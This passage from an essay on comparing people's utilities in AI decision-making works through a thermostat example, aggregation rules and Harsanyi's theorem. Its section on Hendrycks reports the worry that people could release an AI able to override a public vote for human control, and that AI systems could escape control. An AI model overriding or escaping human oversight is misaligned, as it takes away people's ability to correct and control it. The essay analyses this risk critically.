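Suppose a judge thinks the worst position is to be Chloe in a warm house, and sets that at 0. The judge considers it equally good to be Chloe in a cool house or to be Ana or Ben in a warm one, and sets those positions at 1. The judge is indifferent between being Ana or Ben in a cool house and taking an even chance of a position worth 0 or one worth 1, so being either of them in a cool house is worth 0.5. Ana and Ben therefore each have half as much at stake as Chloe, which makes w equal to 2, and the system chooses mild.

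This method lets the judge use everything she knows about people, including how their bodies and histories differ. But another judge might rate being Ana in a cool house at 0.2, in which case w is 1.25 and the system chooses warm. If the judges disagree because one of them has never met anyone who suffers in the heat, more information may help. Or one judge may prefer to be Ana for reasons unrelated to how well Ana's life is going, such as admiring her character. If a judge would rather be Ana because she thinks Ana is better off, the judge has already made the comparison that her preference was supposed to provide.

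Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think we can make sense of extended preferences but doubt that they help anyone who equates well-being with getting what one wants. They argue that, depending on the details, the resulting theory contradicts that view, produces too few comparisons between people, or has other odd commitments.

### Money

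Money is the easiest measure to collect, and it makes people back up their claims with something they value. But adding up dollars, as cost–benefit analysis does, gives more weight to the rich. Economists often estimate how much more by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, which makes the utility of an extra dollar inversely proportional to wealth. Someone with three times the wealth will then pay three times as much for the same gain in utility.

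Suppose Chloe has $90,000, Ana and Ben have $30,000 each, and all three have the same amount of utility at stake. If Ana and Ben would each pay $50 to have the house warm, Chloe would pay $150 to have it cool. Adding dollars then makes w equal to 3, and the system cools the house only because Chloe is richer.

Markets favour the rich in a similar way. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which a person's weight is higher the less an extra dollar adds to her utility. With logarithmic utility and similar tastes, this weight is proportional to her wealth, which Argenziano and Gilboa describe as "one dollar one vote". They blame the distribution of wealth that people bring to the market, not trade itself. Some climate policy analysts deliberately use Negishi's weights because the best policy under equal weights would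 include large immediate transfers from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate.

An analyst could correct for wealth by dividing what each person would pay by her wealth. In the example, this brings w back to 1. But the correction assumes that a dollar is worth the same to any two people who are equally rich, which is itself a comparison between people. Ng (2013), in *Measurements of utility*, accepts money as an approximate measure of benefit but argues that it can't determine the best distribution of income or the best taxes.

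### Sleep, health and reported satisfaction

A system could instead look for signs of how well people are doing. Pearce complains that Samuelson's insistence on observable choices left economists without an agreed language for discussing such evidence, though there is plenty of it. Suppose Ana and Ben each sleep 10 minutes less a night in the cool house than in the warm one, and Chloe sleeps 40 minutes less in the warm house than in the cool one. If we use lost sleep to set the scale, w is 4 and the system cools the house. Suppose the three also rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. Ana's and Ben's ratings are each 2 points higher in the warm house than in the cool one, and Chloe's is 3 points lower. If we use these ratings to set the scale, w is 1.5 and the system warms the house.

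Even if we could perfectly measure the outward signs of people's utility, we would have to assume that utility shows in the same way in everyone before we could compare them. List imagines an unrealistically good case in which some observable sign, such as facial expression, brain activity, or speed of choosing, always rises and falls with a person's utility. If Chloe's readings change three times as much as Ana's, Chloe may feel three times as much, or she may feel the same and show it three times as strongly. The readings fit both explanations, because we can multiply Chloe's utilities by any positive number and divide the change in her readings per unit of utility by the same number without changing a single reading.

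List also describes a method that needs no sensor, which is to treat certain conditions as equally good or bad for everybody. Severe deprivation might be 0 and having plenty of everything might be 1. Health economists do something like this when they calculate quality-adjusted life years, scoring a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0 for every patient, and placing other states of health in between. These reference points don't depend on the options under discussion, so adding an unheated house as an option would not move them. But somebody has to decide that full health is worth the same to everyone.

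### The case against comparing people

Before Robbins doubted the Brahmin's claim, William Stanley Jevons had argued that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that we could never find out if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion. In List's more precise terms, the evidence underdetermines the comparison, because incompatible values of w fit everything we observe. A sceptic may add that no hidden fact makes one of these values correct.

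Comparisons may still be possible. List compares the problem with translation, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought that no evidence about how people speak could settle which. Translators still manage, by using conventions and preferring simple accounts, and List thinks we can compare utilities in a similar way. But either translation would usually lead us to the same rabbit, whereas different values of w lead to different temperatures, so a convention for comparing utilities needs more justification.

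Daniel Hausman made a different argument in 1995, against the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. On this view, Chloe's welfare depends only on how high the actual state of the world is in her ranking. With rankings alone, we can compare people only when they are at the very top or bottom, because there is no natural way to count the possibilities in between. Hausman argued that if people have cardinal utilities with upper and lower limits, the only right method is to put everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1. At the bottom, neither Chloe nor Ana has any of her preferences satisfied, so anyone who thinks Chloe is worse off there must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction.

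Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so someone who can imagine extraordinary bliss comes out worse off than a less imaginative person in the same circumstances. Hausman considered the comparisons this method produces ethically unacceptable, and concluded that welfare is not preference satisfaction. In a 1996 reply that borrows Hausman's title, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that he hasn't shown that his method is the only one. She adds that if we must reject any account of welfare that doesn't yield acceptable comparisons, we might have to reject other plausible accounts too.

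Hausman's argument is a serious problem for a builder who counts only preferences, because judging that Chloe suffers more in the heat than Ana does in the cold seems to require evidence of something besides preferences. The argument does not apply directly to happiness or capabilities.

Defenders of interpersonal comparison point out that people make such comparisons all the time. In List's example, a cook considers replacing Marmite pâté with chocolate crêpes, because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other would only mildly miss it. We would think it odd if the cook said that nobody could know whose feelings were stronger. Hausman replies that people who make such judgements are probably not comparing how well preferences are satisfied. That may be right, but it is an objection to the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, and the cook's judgement could still be sound.

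They also point out that we never observe anyone else's mind, yet doctors treat pain and psychologists study fear. Harsanyi argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, it is bad science to suppose that they differ in some way we can't detect. This is a good reason to reject the Brahmin's claim if he and the untouchable react to things in the same way. The argument is less helpful when people's reactions differ, as Chloe's and Ana's do, because we then have to decide whether their feelings differ or only how they show them.

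For many decisions, a rough comparison is enough. If we are confident that w is between 1 and 2, we can rule out the cool house, which wins only if w is above 2.4. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little content without any interpersonal comparisons. A consistent sceptic therefore has to give up a great deal, including the judgement that a mild headache is a smaller loss than somebody else's broken leg, though this is not evidence that comparisons are meaningful.

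### What better data could settle

A machine with detailed records of people's choices, health and conversations could improve some of these methods considerably.

| Method | Chloe's weight in the examples | Choice | What data could improve | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best range | 1 | warm | Utilities, and which options are likely to arise | That everyone's full range counts the same |
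| Equal spread | about 1 | warm | How likely each option is to arise | That people should have equal influence |
| Noticeable steps | 3 | cool | The number of steps | That every step counts the same |
| Being someone else | 2 or 1.25 | mild or warm | What each person's life is like | Whose judgement to use |
| Money | 3 | cool | What people would pay, and their wealth | Whether and how to correct for wealth |
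| Lost sleep | 4 | cool | How much sleep each person loses | That a lost minute counts the same |
| Reported satisfaction | 1.5 | warm | How people use the rating scale | That the same rating means the same welfare |

The largest improvements would probably be in extended sympathy and reported satisfaction, where ignorance causes much of the error. A judge who has read thousands of accounts by people who can't tolerate heat will make fewer mistakes about Chloe than one who relies only on personal experience. Researchers can also ask people to rate the same fictional person's life. If Chloe gives that life a 4 and Ana gives it a 6, they probably use the scale differently, and the system can adjust their other ratings. The adjustment assumes that both women imagine the same life when they read the description.

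Better data would improve range scaling and equal spread much less. Even if a system estimated everyone's utilities perfectly and knew every option they will ever face, these methods would still take no account of evidence that one person suffers more than another. They are rules about how much influence to give people, so they have to be justified on grounds of fairness.

A machine could also ask people how they already compare each other's discomfort. If all three housemates agree that the heat bothers Chloe about twice as much as the cold bothers Ana or Ben, the machine can set w at 2 and choose mild. This relies on their judgement rather than on a measurement of anyone's utility. If they disagreed, with Chloe saying 3 and Ana saying 1, the machine would need some other method.

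## Choosing a rule for weighing gains against losses

Suppose the housemates accept a weight of 1 for Chloe, which makes the total highest in a warm house. Chloe could accept that weight and still object to adding up the gains and losses, because she alone loses from a decision that benefits two other people. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that AI systems generally put people in this position, because a system maximises one measurable objective while people's objectives conflict. Almost everything the system does therefore creates winners and losers, and anyone who judges it has to say how to weigh the gains against the losses.

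### Six rules for one house

The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi derived it from assumptions about choice under risk. The rule ignores how the total is shared. A house that gave Ana, Ben and Chloe two thirds each would tie with the warm house, which gives Ana and Ben 1 each and Chloe 0, because both total 2. The rule's defenders can still appeal to the old utilitarian argument for moving money from rich to poor.

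Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best. In this house, that is the mild setting. Maximin ranks warm and cool equally, since both leave somebody with 0. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, who has 1 in the warm house and 0 in the cool one, so warm comes second. People often associate maximin with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to income, opportunities and similar goods rather than to utility.

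The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying people's gains over what they would have if they failed to agree. If failing to agree would leave each person as badly off as under their own worst option, mild scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the other two score 0.

Other rules add up utilities but give extra weight to the worse off. One rule counts the lowest utility three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. Another adds the square roots of the utilities, which favors the worse off because a given gain raises the square root more when the starting utility is low. We also have to choose how much priority to give the worse off. If we raise utilities to a power between 0 and 1 instead of taking square roots, a lower power gives them more priority. Mild wins when the power is below about 0.71, and warm wins when it is above.

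| Rule | Warm | Mild | Cool | What it has to compare between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **2** | 1.7 | 1 | Gains and losses |
| Maximin | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | Levels |
| Leximin | second | **first** | third | Levels |
| Product of gains | 0 | **0.18** | 0 | Percentage changes from a fixed zero |
| Sum weighted by position | 3 | **3.3** | 1 | Levels and gains |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | **2.26** | 1 | Levels and gains, with a common zero |

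*"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* describes a proposal of the square-root kind for AI agents. It keeps everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, then applies a function that favours dissatisfied people. This is meant to guard against tyrannical majorities and evil intentions, though the proposal's author calls it a hack. In the earlier case where Ben enjoyed Chloe's discomfort, the utilities were the same as here, so the system would choose mild without having to detect his malice. But the function protects Chloe only because she is badly off, and it would do less than the plain sum to protect a prosperous person whom everyone envied.

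Maximin and the product can also protect people at an absurd loss to others. Suppose a faulty boiler would leave each housemate with 0.01. Both rules rank that outcome above the warm house, because somebody in the warm house has 0. Adding square roots favors the warm house, which scores 2 against 0.3 for the faulty boiler.

### What survives when comparisons are limited

Rewriting Chloe's utilities shows what a rule relies on. If we add 1 to all of them, the sum still selects warm, but maximin switches from mild to warm because Chloe is no longer the worst off at warm. If we triple them instead, the sum switches to cool, while maximin and the product still select mild. Tripling Chloe's utilities triples every product, so the product's ranking can't change, and a builder who uses it never has to choose w.

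Sen set up a framework for this kind of test in 1970. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, and Kevin Roberts in 1980, worked out which rules remain when only some comparisons of utility are meaningful. The results in the table apply to rules that handle every possible set of utilities, respect unanimity, and rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. Except in the first row, the rules must also treat people alike.

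| What can be compared between people | What survives |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even if each person's utility is cardinal | Only rules with a dictator |
| Gains and losses | The sum |
| Levels | Rules that follow whoever holds a given position, such as the worst off; leximin, if the rule must also ignore people who are unaffected and never put the best off before the worst off |
| Levels and gains | The sum, leximin, and rules that adjust the average for how unequal people are |
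| Percentage changes from each person's own zero | The product, if utilities are positive and small changes never make the ranking jump |
| Everything, including a common zero | A large family that includes the sum, the product and the sum of square roots |

The first row leads back to a dictator, which we can show with just Ana and Chloe. Suppose the rule favors Ana when she gains 0.4 and Chloe loses 0.5. If nothing can be compared between them, we can rescale each woman's utilities separately and add constants without changing the answer. The rule must therefore still favor Ana when her gain shrinks to 0.001, Chloe's loss grows to 1,000, and both start from any levels we like. Every conflict between the two can be produced from the first in this way, so the rule always favors Ana.

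Treating the first conflict as a tie doesn't help, because the rule would then also have to treat it as a tie when Ana gains more and Chloe loses less. Both outcomes would be ranked equal to the starting point, and therefore to each other, even though both women prefer the second. With more people, a longer argument of the same kind narrows the winning side down to one person.

The product avoids this result by fixing each person's zero. We can still stretch Chloe's utilities but can't shift them, so a fall from 1 to 0.5 is always a halving. However, somebody has to choose the zero, and that choice can affect the outcome. Suppose the house stays unheated in January until the three agree. An unheated house is worth −1 to Ana and Ben and 0.4 to Chloe. A warm house would leave Chloe worse off than no agreement, so it is ruled out. Measured as gains over no agreement, mild scores 1.6 × 1.6 ×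 0.1 = 0.256 and cool scores 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The system chooses cool because Chloe has the least to lose if they don't agree.

### Whose gains and losses

All these rules start from a list of people. Suppose the housemates get a husky whose utilities for the three temperatures match Chloe's. If the husky counts as much as a person, adding it has the same effect as doubling Chloe's weight. The totals become 2, 2.2 and 2, and the system chooses mild.

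Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of who counts "standing" and argues that designers can't leave it to the AI, because any procedure for answering it must begin with somebody's views. American women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum's examples show that the decision is hard even among living humans. A self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants will tend to go faster and pollute more, which harms everyone else. Leaving out children under 15 would exclude about a quarter of humanity, and leaving out psychopaths would require a definition of psychopathy, which has changed considerably over time.

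Baum is mainly concerned with whose ethical views a system counts. A system can also count someone's welfare without asking for their views, as parents do with a baby. This matters most for animals and people who don't exist yet, who can't tell the system anything. Baum warns that because people usually care less about the distant future than about their own future, an AI that counts only the present generation's views could help that generation use up resources and leave its descendants with the consequences.

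A further problem arises when a decision affects how many people will exist in the future. Ten people with a utility of 5 each have a total of 50, and 20 people with a utility of 2 each have a total of 40. If we add 2 to everyone's utility, the totals become 70 and 80, and the larger group now ranks higher. Shifting the scale this way wouldn't change the ranking if the same people existed under every option. When the number of people varies, somebody has to set the zero by deciding what level of utility makes a life worth adding.

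Even with an agreed zero, adding up happiness leads to a conclusion that few people like. As Russell explains, Parfit began with a population of very happy people and compared it with one twice as large whose members are slightly less happy. The second has the higher total, and repeating the step leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Using average happiness instead avoids this, but the average rises if everyone below it disappears, and it falls when a happy person is added who is less happy than average. Russell suspects that some basic principle is missing, and notes that an AI system asked to plan climate policy might have to compare populations of different sizes.

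### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to maximising the sum of everyone's welfare by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that feels pleasure and pain far more intensely than anyone else. Each further unit of resources benefits the monster more than it would benefit any other person, so maximising the sum means giving the monster everything.

Russell doesn't think it is enough to reply that utility monsters don't exist, because humans are already utility monsters compared with rats, and pay little attention to what rats want. The example depends on the monster's gains not shrinking as it gets more. If everyone's utility rises with the logarithm of what they have, a being with 1,000 times the usual weight gets 1,000 times an ordinary person's share, so ordinary people still get something.

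Scaling everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 removes the utility monster's advantage, and so does maximizing the product of utilities instead of the sum. Maximin gives the monster nothing extra unless it is the worst off. But under maximin, a person who is very badly off and very hard to help can absorb everyone's resources for tiny improvements.

None of these remedies limits the influence a group gains from its numbers. Suppose the three housemates share their electricity with 997 copies of an AI system that has standing, and each one's utility is proportional to its share. Maximizing the product of their utilities would divide the electricity equally, leaving the humans with 0.3 per cent between them. Even if a builder caps the intensity of each being's claim, beings that are easy to copy can still outweigh everyone else.

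### Hendrycks's criticism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this is a practical danger. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If AI systems turn out to be sentient and get more pleasure from each watt than humans do, the view seems to recommend giving them the resources even if humanity dies out. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and discuss a compromise that would leave humans with 0.01 per cent of resources.

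Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies could be dangerous even if they don't want humanity to go extinct. They might have to choose between securing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormous amount of AI happiness. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, these utilitarians might consider the vote a serious mistake and release a system able to override it.

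The essay's evidence about the companies is weaker than its argument about the theory. Much of that evidence consists of personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many utilitarians. The essay also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Neither the ties nor the estimate shows how the people who train AI systems would act in such a dilemma, and Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction.

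A utilitarian has several answers. A system that escapes human control would probably not maximise anybody's happiness, including its own, which is a strong reason to keep control until alignment is solved. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, or whether their lives would be good if they did. And if the future is as large as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, protecting humanity would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the future's value. A utilitarian might add that an unpopular conclusion isn't always wrong, since slave owners also objected to counting everyone equally.

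These answers are good reasons for caution today, but most depend on our uncertainty. If we became confident that AI systems were conscious, happy and competing with us, a consistent total utilitarian would have to favour them.

But the objection applies only when a builder counts pleasure instead of preferences, gives AI systems standing, and treats the creation of happy beings as a gain. Russell's proposal makes none of these choices. His machines serve human preferences, and most humans strongly prefer not to be replaced. A builder can therefore add up utilities without accepting Hendrycks's worst case, although leaving sentient machines out of the sum would also need a justification.

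### Loyalty and impartiality

Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to those they are more closely connected to. This fits the way parents care for their children. It also makes strangers count for less, so a powerful system that weighted people by their connection to its owner could neglect most of humanity.

Russell's household robot, Robbie, faces the same choice on a smaller scale. An impartial Robbie would go to help people in Somalia instead of cooking Harriet's dinner, while a loyal one would delay planes for her. We can write the extra loyalty Russell recommends as a number L. Robbie multiplies Harriet's utilities by L and everyone else's by 1.

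If Robbie's help in Somalia would do 1,000 times as much good as cooking Harriet's dinner, he stays home only if L is above 1,000. But then he will also delay the plane whenever the passengers together lose less than 1,000 times what Harriet gains. No value of L makes Robbie both useful to Harriet and safe for everyone else.

In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson raises the objection that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her, but he isn't very worried about it. He expects that if most people have such robots, the robots will watch for cheating and cooperate to stop it, much as human servants would. That may work where robots are equally capable and widely owned, but it would do little to protect people without one.

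A better solution may be to give Robbie two standards. He could favour Harriet when deciding how to spend his time, but give her no extra weight when his actions would make others worse off. A reader of Hanson's review similarly suggested that a utility function can treat departures from the status quo asymmetrically. A utilitarian will ask why a harm matters more than withholding an equally large benefit. As with the product, the builder also has to specify the status quo, though it is fairly clear in the supermarket queue.

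Russell also suggests that society could compensate Harriet for Robbie's absence, and that robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia. Coordination would reduce the conflict, since Robbie's trip does less good if enough other robots are already there. Russell demands more impartiality of machines than of people because people have rights that limit what they owe to others, while we would expect a robot to sacrifice itself to save a life, though that expectation would need defending if robots had moral standing.

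### Does the sum respect different values?

Many critics doubt that one objective can serve people whose values differ. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, wrote that no single idea of the good life suits everyone. Russell replied, as Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, that an AI which maximises the sum of everyone's utilities necessarily respects plural values. If its action affects only Chinese people, he argued, its choice will reflect their values, and the same holds for Americans. If the action affects both groups and they disagree, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether an AI system or the United Nations.

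The reply works well when people can be served separately. If each bedroom had its own thermostat, the system would warm Ana's and Ben's rooms and cool Chloe's, and the total would be 3. But any rule that respects unanimity would do the same, provided nobody cared about the other rooms, so this result doesn't favor the sum over those rules. With a single thermostat, the rules give different results, and maximizing the sum gives Chloe her worst option every day. National groups are more like the shared house than the separate bedrooms, because Chinese people disagree with one another, as Americans do.

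Russell doesn't count everyone's preferences as they stand. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he gives no weight to sadism, pride or envy. In his book, he is more hesitant about excluding pride and envy, because they are hard to separate from other feelings and may be part of self-respect. In a society where honour matters greatly, ignoring pride would leave out something that many people value.

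He also told Gardels that a person's right to life always outweighs a religious belief that requires killing him. Adding up gains and losses can't guarantee this. If a million believers each gained 0.001 from the killing, their total gain would be 1,000, and the victim's loss would have to exceed 1,000 to prevent it. To protect the victim in every case, the builder has to either add a rule that no total can override or leave such preferences out of the sum.

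Some people also have values about how preferences should be combined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat as a separate thesis the claim that a system serving many people should maximise their aggregate preferences. Someone can agree that everyone's preferences matter and still reject that thesis. She may think, for example, that a promise should not be broken just to raise the total. Including her dislike of broken promises in the total doesn't meet her objection, because that dislike would still be traded off against other preferences.

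Counting each person's own preferences can penalise kindness. In an example of Russell's, Bob cares about Alice, who cares only about herself. Suppose they share £100, each gets well-being equal to the logarithm of their own money, and Bob's utility also includes half of Alice's well-being. A system that maximises the sum of their utilities counts her well-being one and a half times and his once, so it gives her £60 and him £40. Russell argues that Bob would be at peace with this and would refuse a transfer from Alice. With these numbers, though, he would welcome one, because his own utility, including his concern for her, is highest when he has about £67. If the builder counted only well-being, and not Bob's concern for Alice, each would get £50.

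## Weighing people when outcomes are risky and beliefs differ

The rules compared so far rank outcomes that are certain. A real heating system usually chooses between gambles, because the boiler may fail or the weather may change. John Harsanyi showed that this risk provides an argument for adding up people's utilities instead of, say, favouring whoever is worst off.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

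Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group that has to choose between lotteries and agrees on all the probabilities. In its usual modern form, his theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries meet the conditions for expected utility.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
- If everyone considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If somebody also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

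The group therefore ranks lotteries by the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, where each U is one person's utility and each w is some positive weight. Harsanyi's original version required only that the group be indifferent whenever everyone is, which allows zero or negative weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Suppose Ana's and Chloe's utilities both run from 0 to 1. Let g(a, c) be the group's utility when Ana's utility is a and Chloe's is c, with g(0, 0) = 0.

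1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (a, c) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, c). Ana has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Chloe has an even chance of c or 0 in both. Neither has a preference, so the group has none.
2. The group maximises expected utility, so ½g(a, c) + ½g(0, 0) = ½g(a, 0) + ½g(0, c). This simplifies to g(a, c) = g(a, 0) + g(0, c).
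3. Ana is indifferent between a for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Chloe has 0 either way, the group is indifferent too, so g(a, 0) = a × g(1, 0). In the same way, g(0, c) = c × g(0, 1).
4. Therefore g(a, c) = a × g(1, 0) + c × g(0, 1), which is a weighted sum.

This proof assumes that any utility for Ana can occur together with any utility for Chloe. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* proves the result geometrically without Harsanyi's unstated assumptions, but then the weights may not be unique. In the shared house, Ana and Ben have identical utilities, so weights of 1 and 1 for them produce the same ranking as weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

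The theorem rules out, for example, a system that maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. Such a system might have to choose between giving Ana and Chloe a utility of 0.4 each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both women prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, but the system chooses 0.4 each because the toss always leaves someone with 0. A system that adds the square roots of their utilities also chooses 0.4 each, which scores about 1.26, while the toss scores 1.

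*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to AI. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would collectively want if they knew more. The essay argues that an AI that maximises expected utility, but not a weighted sum of people's utilities, could make a choice that everyone considers worse than an available alternative. Anyone who wants such an AI to put extra value on equality has to accept that risk.

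But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Any positive w for Chloe satisfies the premises, so the system could still choose warm, mild or cool, and its builder needs some method of comparing people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding a principle of impartiality gives equal weights. This principle treats two outcomes as equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, so it makes sense only if we can already compare Ana's level with Chloe's.

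### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had reached a similar formula in 1953 by a different argument. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she becomes Chloe, she judges the options by Chloe's preferences. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks options by the average of everyone's utilities, which for a fixed group gives the same ranking as the sum.

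Suppose the observer thinks Chloe has twice as much at stake as Ana or Ben. The observer then values a warm house at (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. She values a mild house at (0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or about 0.73, and a cool one at about 0.67, so she chooses mild. Like the judge in Arrow's extended sympathy, the observer has to compare the stakes herself, because the housemates' preferences don't reveal them.

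John Rawls later put people behind a similar "veil of ignorance" and argued that they would follow maximin. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Harsanyi asked the same question but answered it with standard decision theory. Maximin is so cautious that someone who follows it would turn down a huge gain in every other position to avoid a tiny loss in the worst one, however unlikely she was to end up there.

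### Whether the sum measures welfare

Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum represent how people choose between lotteries, and that the theorem does not connect those numbers to how well people's lives go. Suppose each housemate's utility is the square root of their welfare, and Chloe's weight is 2.

| | Warm | Mild | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of Ana and of Ben | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
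| Utility of Chloe | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Weighted total of utility** | 2 | **2.2** | 2 |
| Welfare of Ana and of Ben | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Welfare of Chloe | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Weighted total of welfare** | **2** | 1.22 | **2** |

Mild has the highest total utility, but its total welfare is far below the highest, and no weight would make it the highest. In this example, Chloe is indifferent between a mild house and an even chance of a warm or cool one because she dislikes taking risks with her welfare. A mild house gives her only a quarter of the welfare that a cool one does.

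The economist John Weymark added that whether the group's ranking follows a sum depends on how we choose to represent preferences as numbers. If we square everyone's expected utility, the new numbers still rank all lotteries correctly for each person, but the group's ranking then follows a weighted sum of the square roots of these numbers. The theorem therefore can't show that a plain sum is the only correct form.

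Greaves replies that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes, where "twice the size" might mean twice the side length or twice the volume. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a definite meaning, and Greaves calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". Though that may be fair to Harsanyi, someone building an AI still has to pick a meaning. For example, we could measure well-being by asking how many years in one condition are as good as one year in another, and the resulting numbers could lead to a different temperature.

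Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on a definition. They start with a traditional utilitarian who adds up welfare when outcomes are certain, and suppose she can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, her ranking must also follow a weighted sum of utilities. If the outcomes are varied enough, the two sums can rank them all the same way only if each person's utility increases linearly with their welfare, which means utility can't be the square root of welfare.

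The two sums in the table conflict, so someone who adds up welfare there must break one of the premises, in this case unanimity. Ana and Ben prefer a mild house to a coin toss between warm and cool, and Chloe is indifferent. But the toss has an expected total welfare of 2, against 1.22 for mild, so someone adding up welfare would choose the toss. She could defend this by saying that the housemates are too cautious for their own good. If she isn't willing to say that, Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument is an objection to her choice. The argument supports only a weighted sum, however, so it doesn't show that people should count equally.

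Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is important even if Sen is right, because it shows that attitudes to risk and to inequality go together. If it is better for Chloe to avoid gambling with her welfare, a group that follows Harsanyi will favour the worse off to a matching degree. To get Bentham's plain sum of welfare, we would have to say that keeping her current welfare is just as good for Chloe as an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge that this looks implausible at first.

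### A fair coin

Ana and Chloe both want the only ticket to a concert, and it is worth the same to each of them. If giving it to Ana is just as good as giving it to Chloe, a group that maximises expected utility must consider tossing a coin for the ticket just as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance. As *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) recounts, Sen developed the objection in 1970 and Harsanyi responded in 1975.

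Defenders of expected utility can say that Diamond has described the outcomes too thinly. Chloe may mind losing a fair toss less than being passed over, in which case the toss already gives her more utility. This saves the theorem but makes it harder to test, because we could explain away almost any counterexample by adding detail to the outcomes. Defenders can also object that if tossing a coin is strictly better than giving Ana the ticket, the group seems to have a reason to toss again whenever the coin comes up for Ana. It can avoid this only by taking into account that Chloe has already had her chance.

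A commenter on the CEV essay gives an example with more at stake. One agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Both would do better with an even lottery than by fighting, but choosing paperclips or staples outright would leave one of them worse off than fighting would. For both to accept a shared AI, it has to prefer the lottery to either certain outcome, and no expected-utility maximiser can do that. They could toss a coin first and then build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. The commenter replies that this AI would not hold their joint preference, since the agents would have done all the compromising before they built it.

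Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* studies groups that give up expected utility and instead judge each option by the lowest of several weighted sums of people's expected utilities. For example, a group of two might put a weight of 3/4 on whoever is worse off and 1/4 on the other. Giving the ticket straight to Ana or Chloe then scores 1/4, and tossing a coin for it scores 1/2, so the group prefers the toss, as Diamond does.

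With a rule like this, we can work out from the group's choices how it compares people. While Chloe is worse off than Ana, the group will give up three units of Ana's utility for one of Chloe's. Once Chloe is better off, it will give up only a third of a unit. The rate changes where the group considers the two women equally well off, which shows how their scales line up. Under a plain sum the rate never changes, so we can triple Chloe's utilities and divide her weight by three without changing any of the group's choices. Mononen proves that we can recover the weights whenever every transfer between people affects the group's ranking in some situation.

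This method would be useful for studying a government that has been making such choices for years, but a builder who hasn't yet decided what the group should prefer has no choices to study. The method also reveals only the comparisons a group makes, which may be unfair.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

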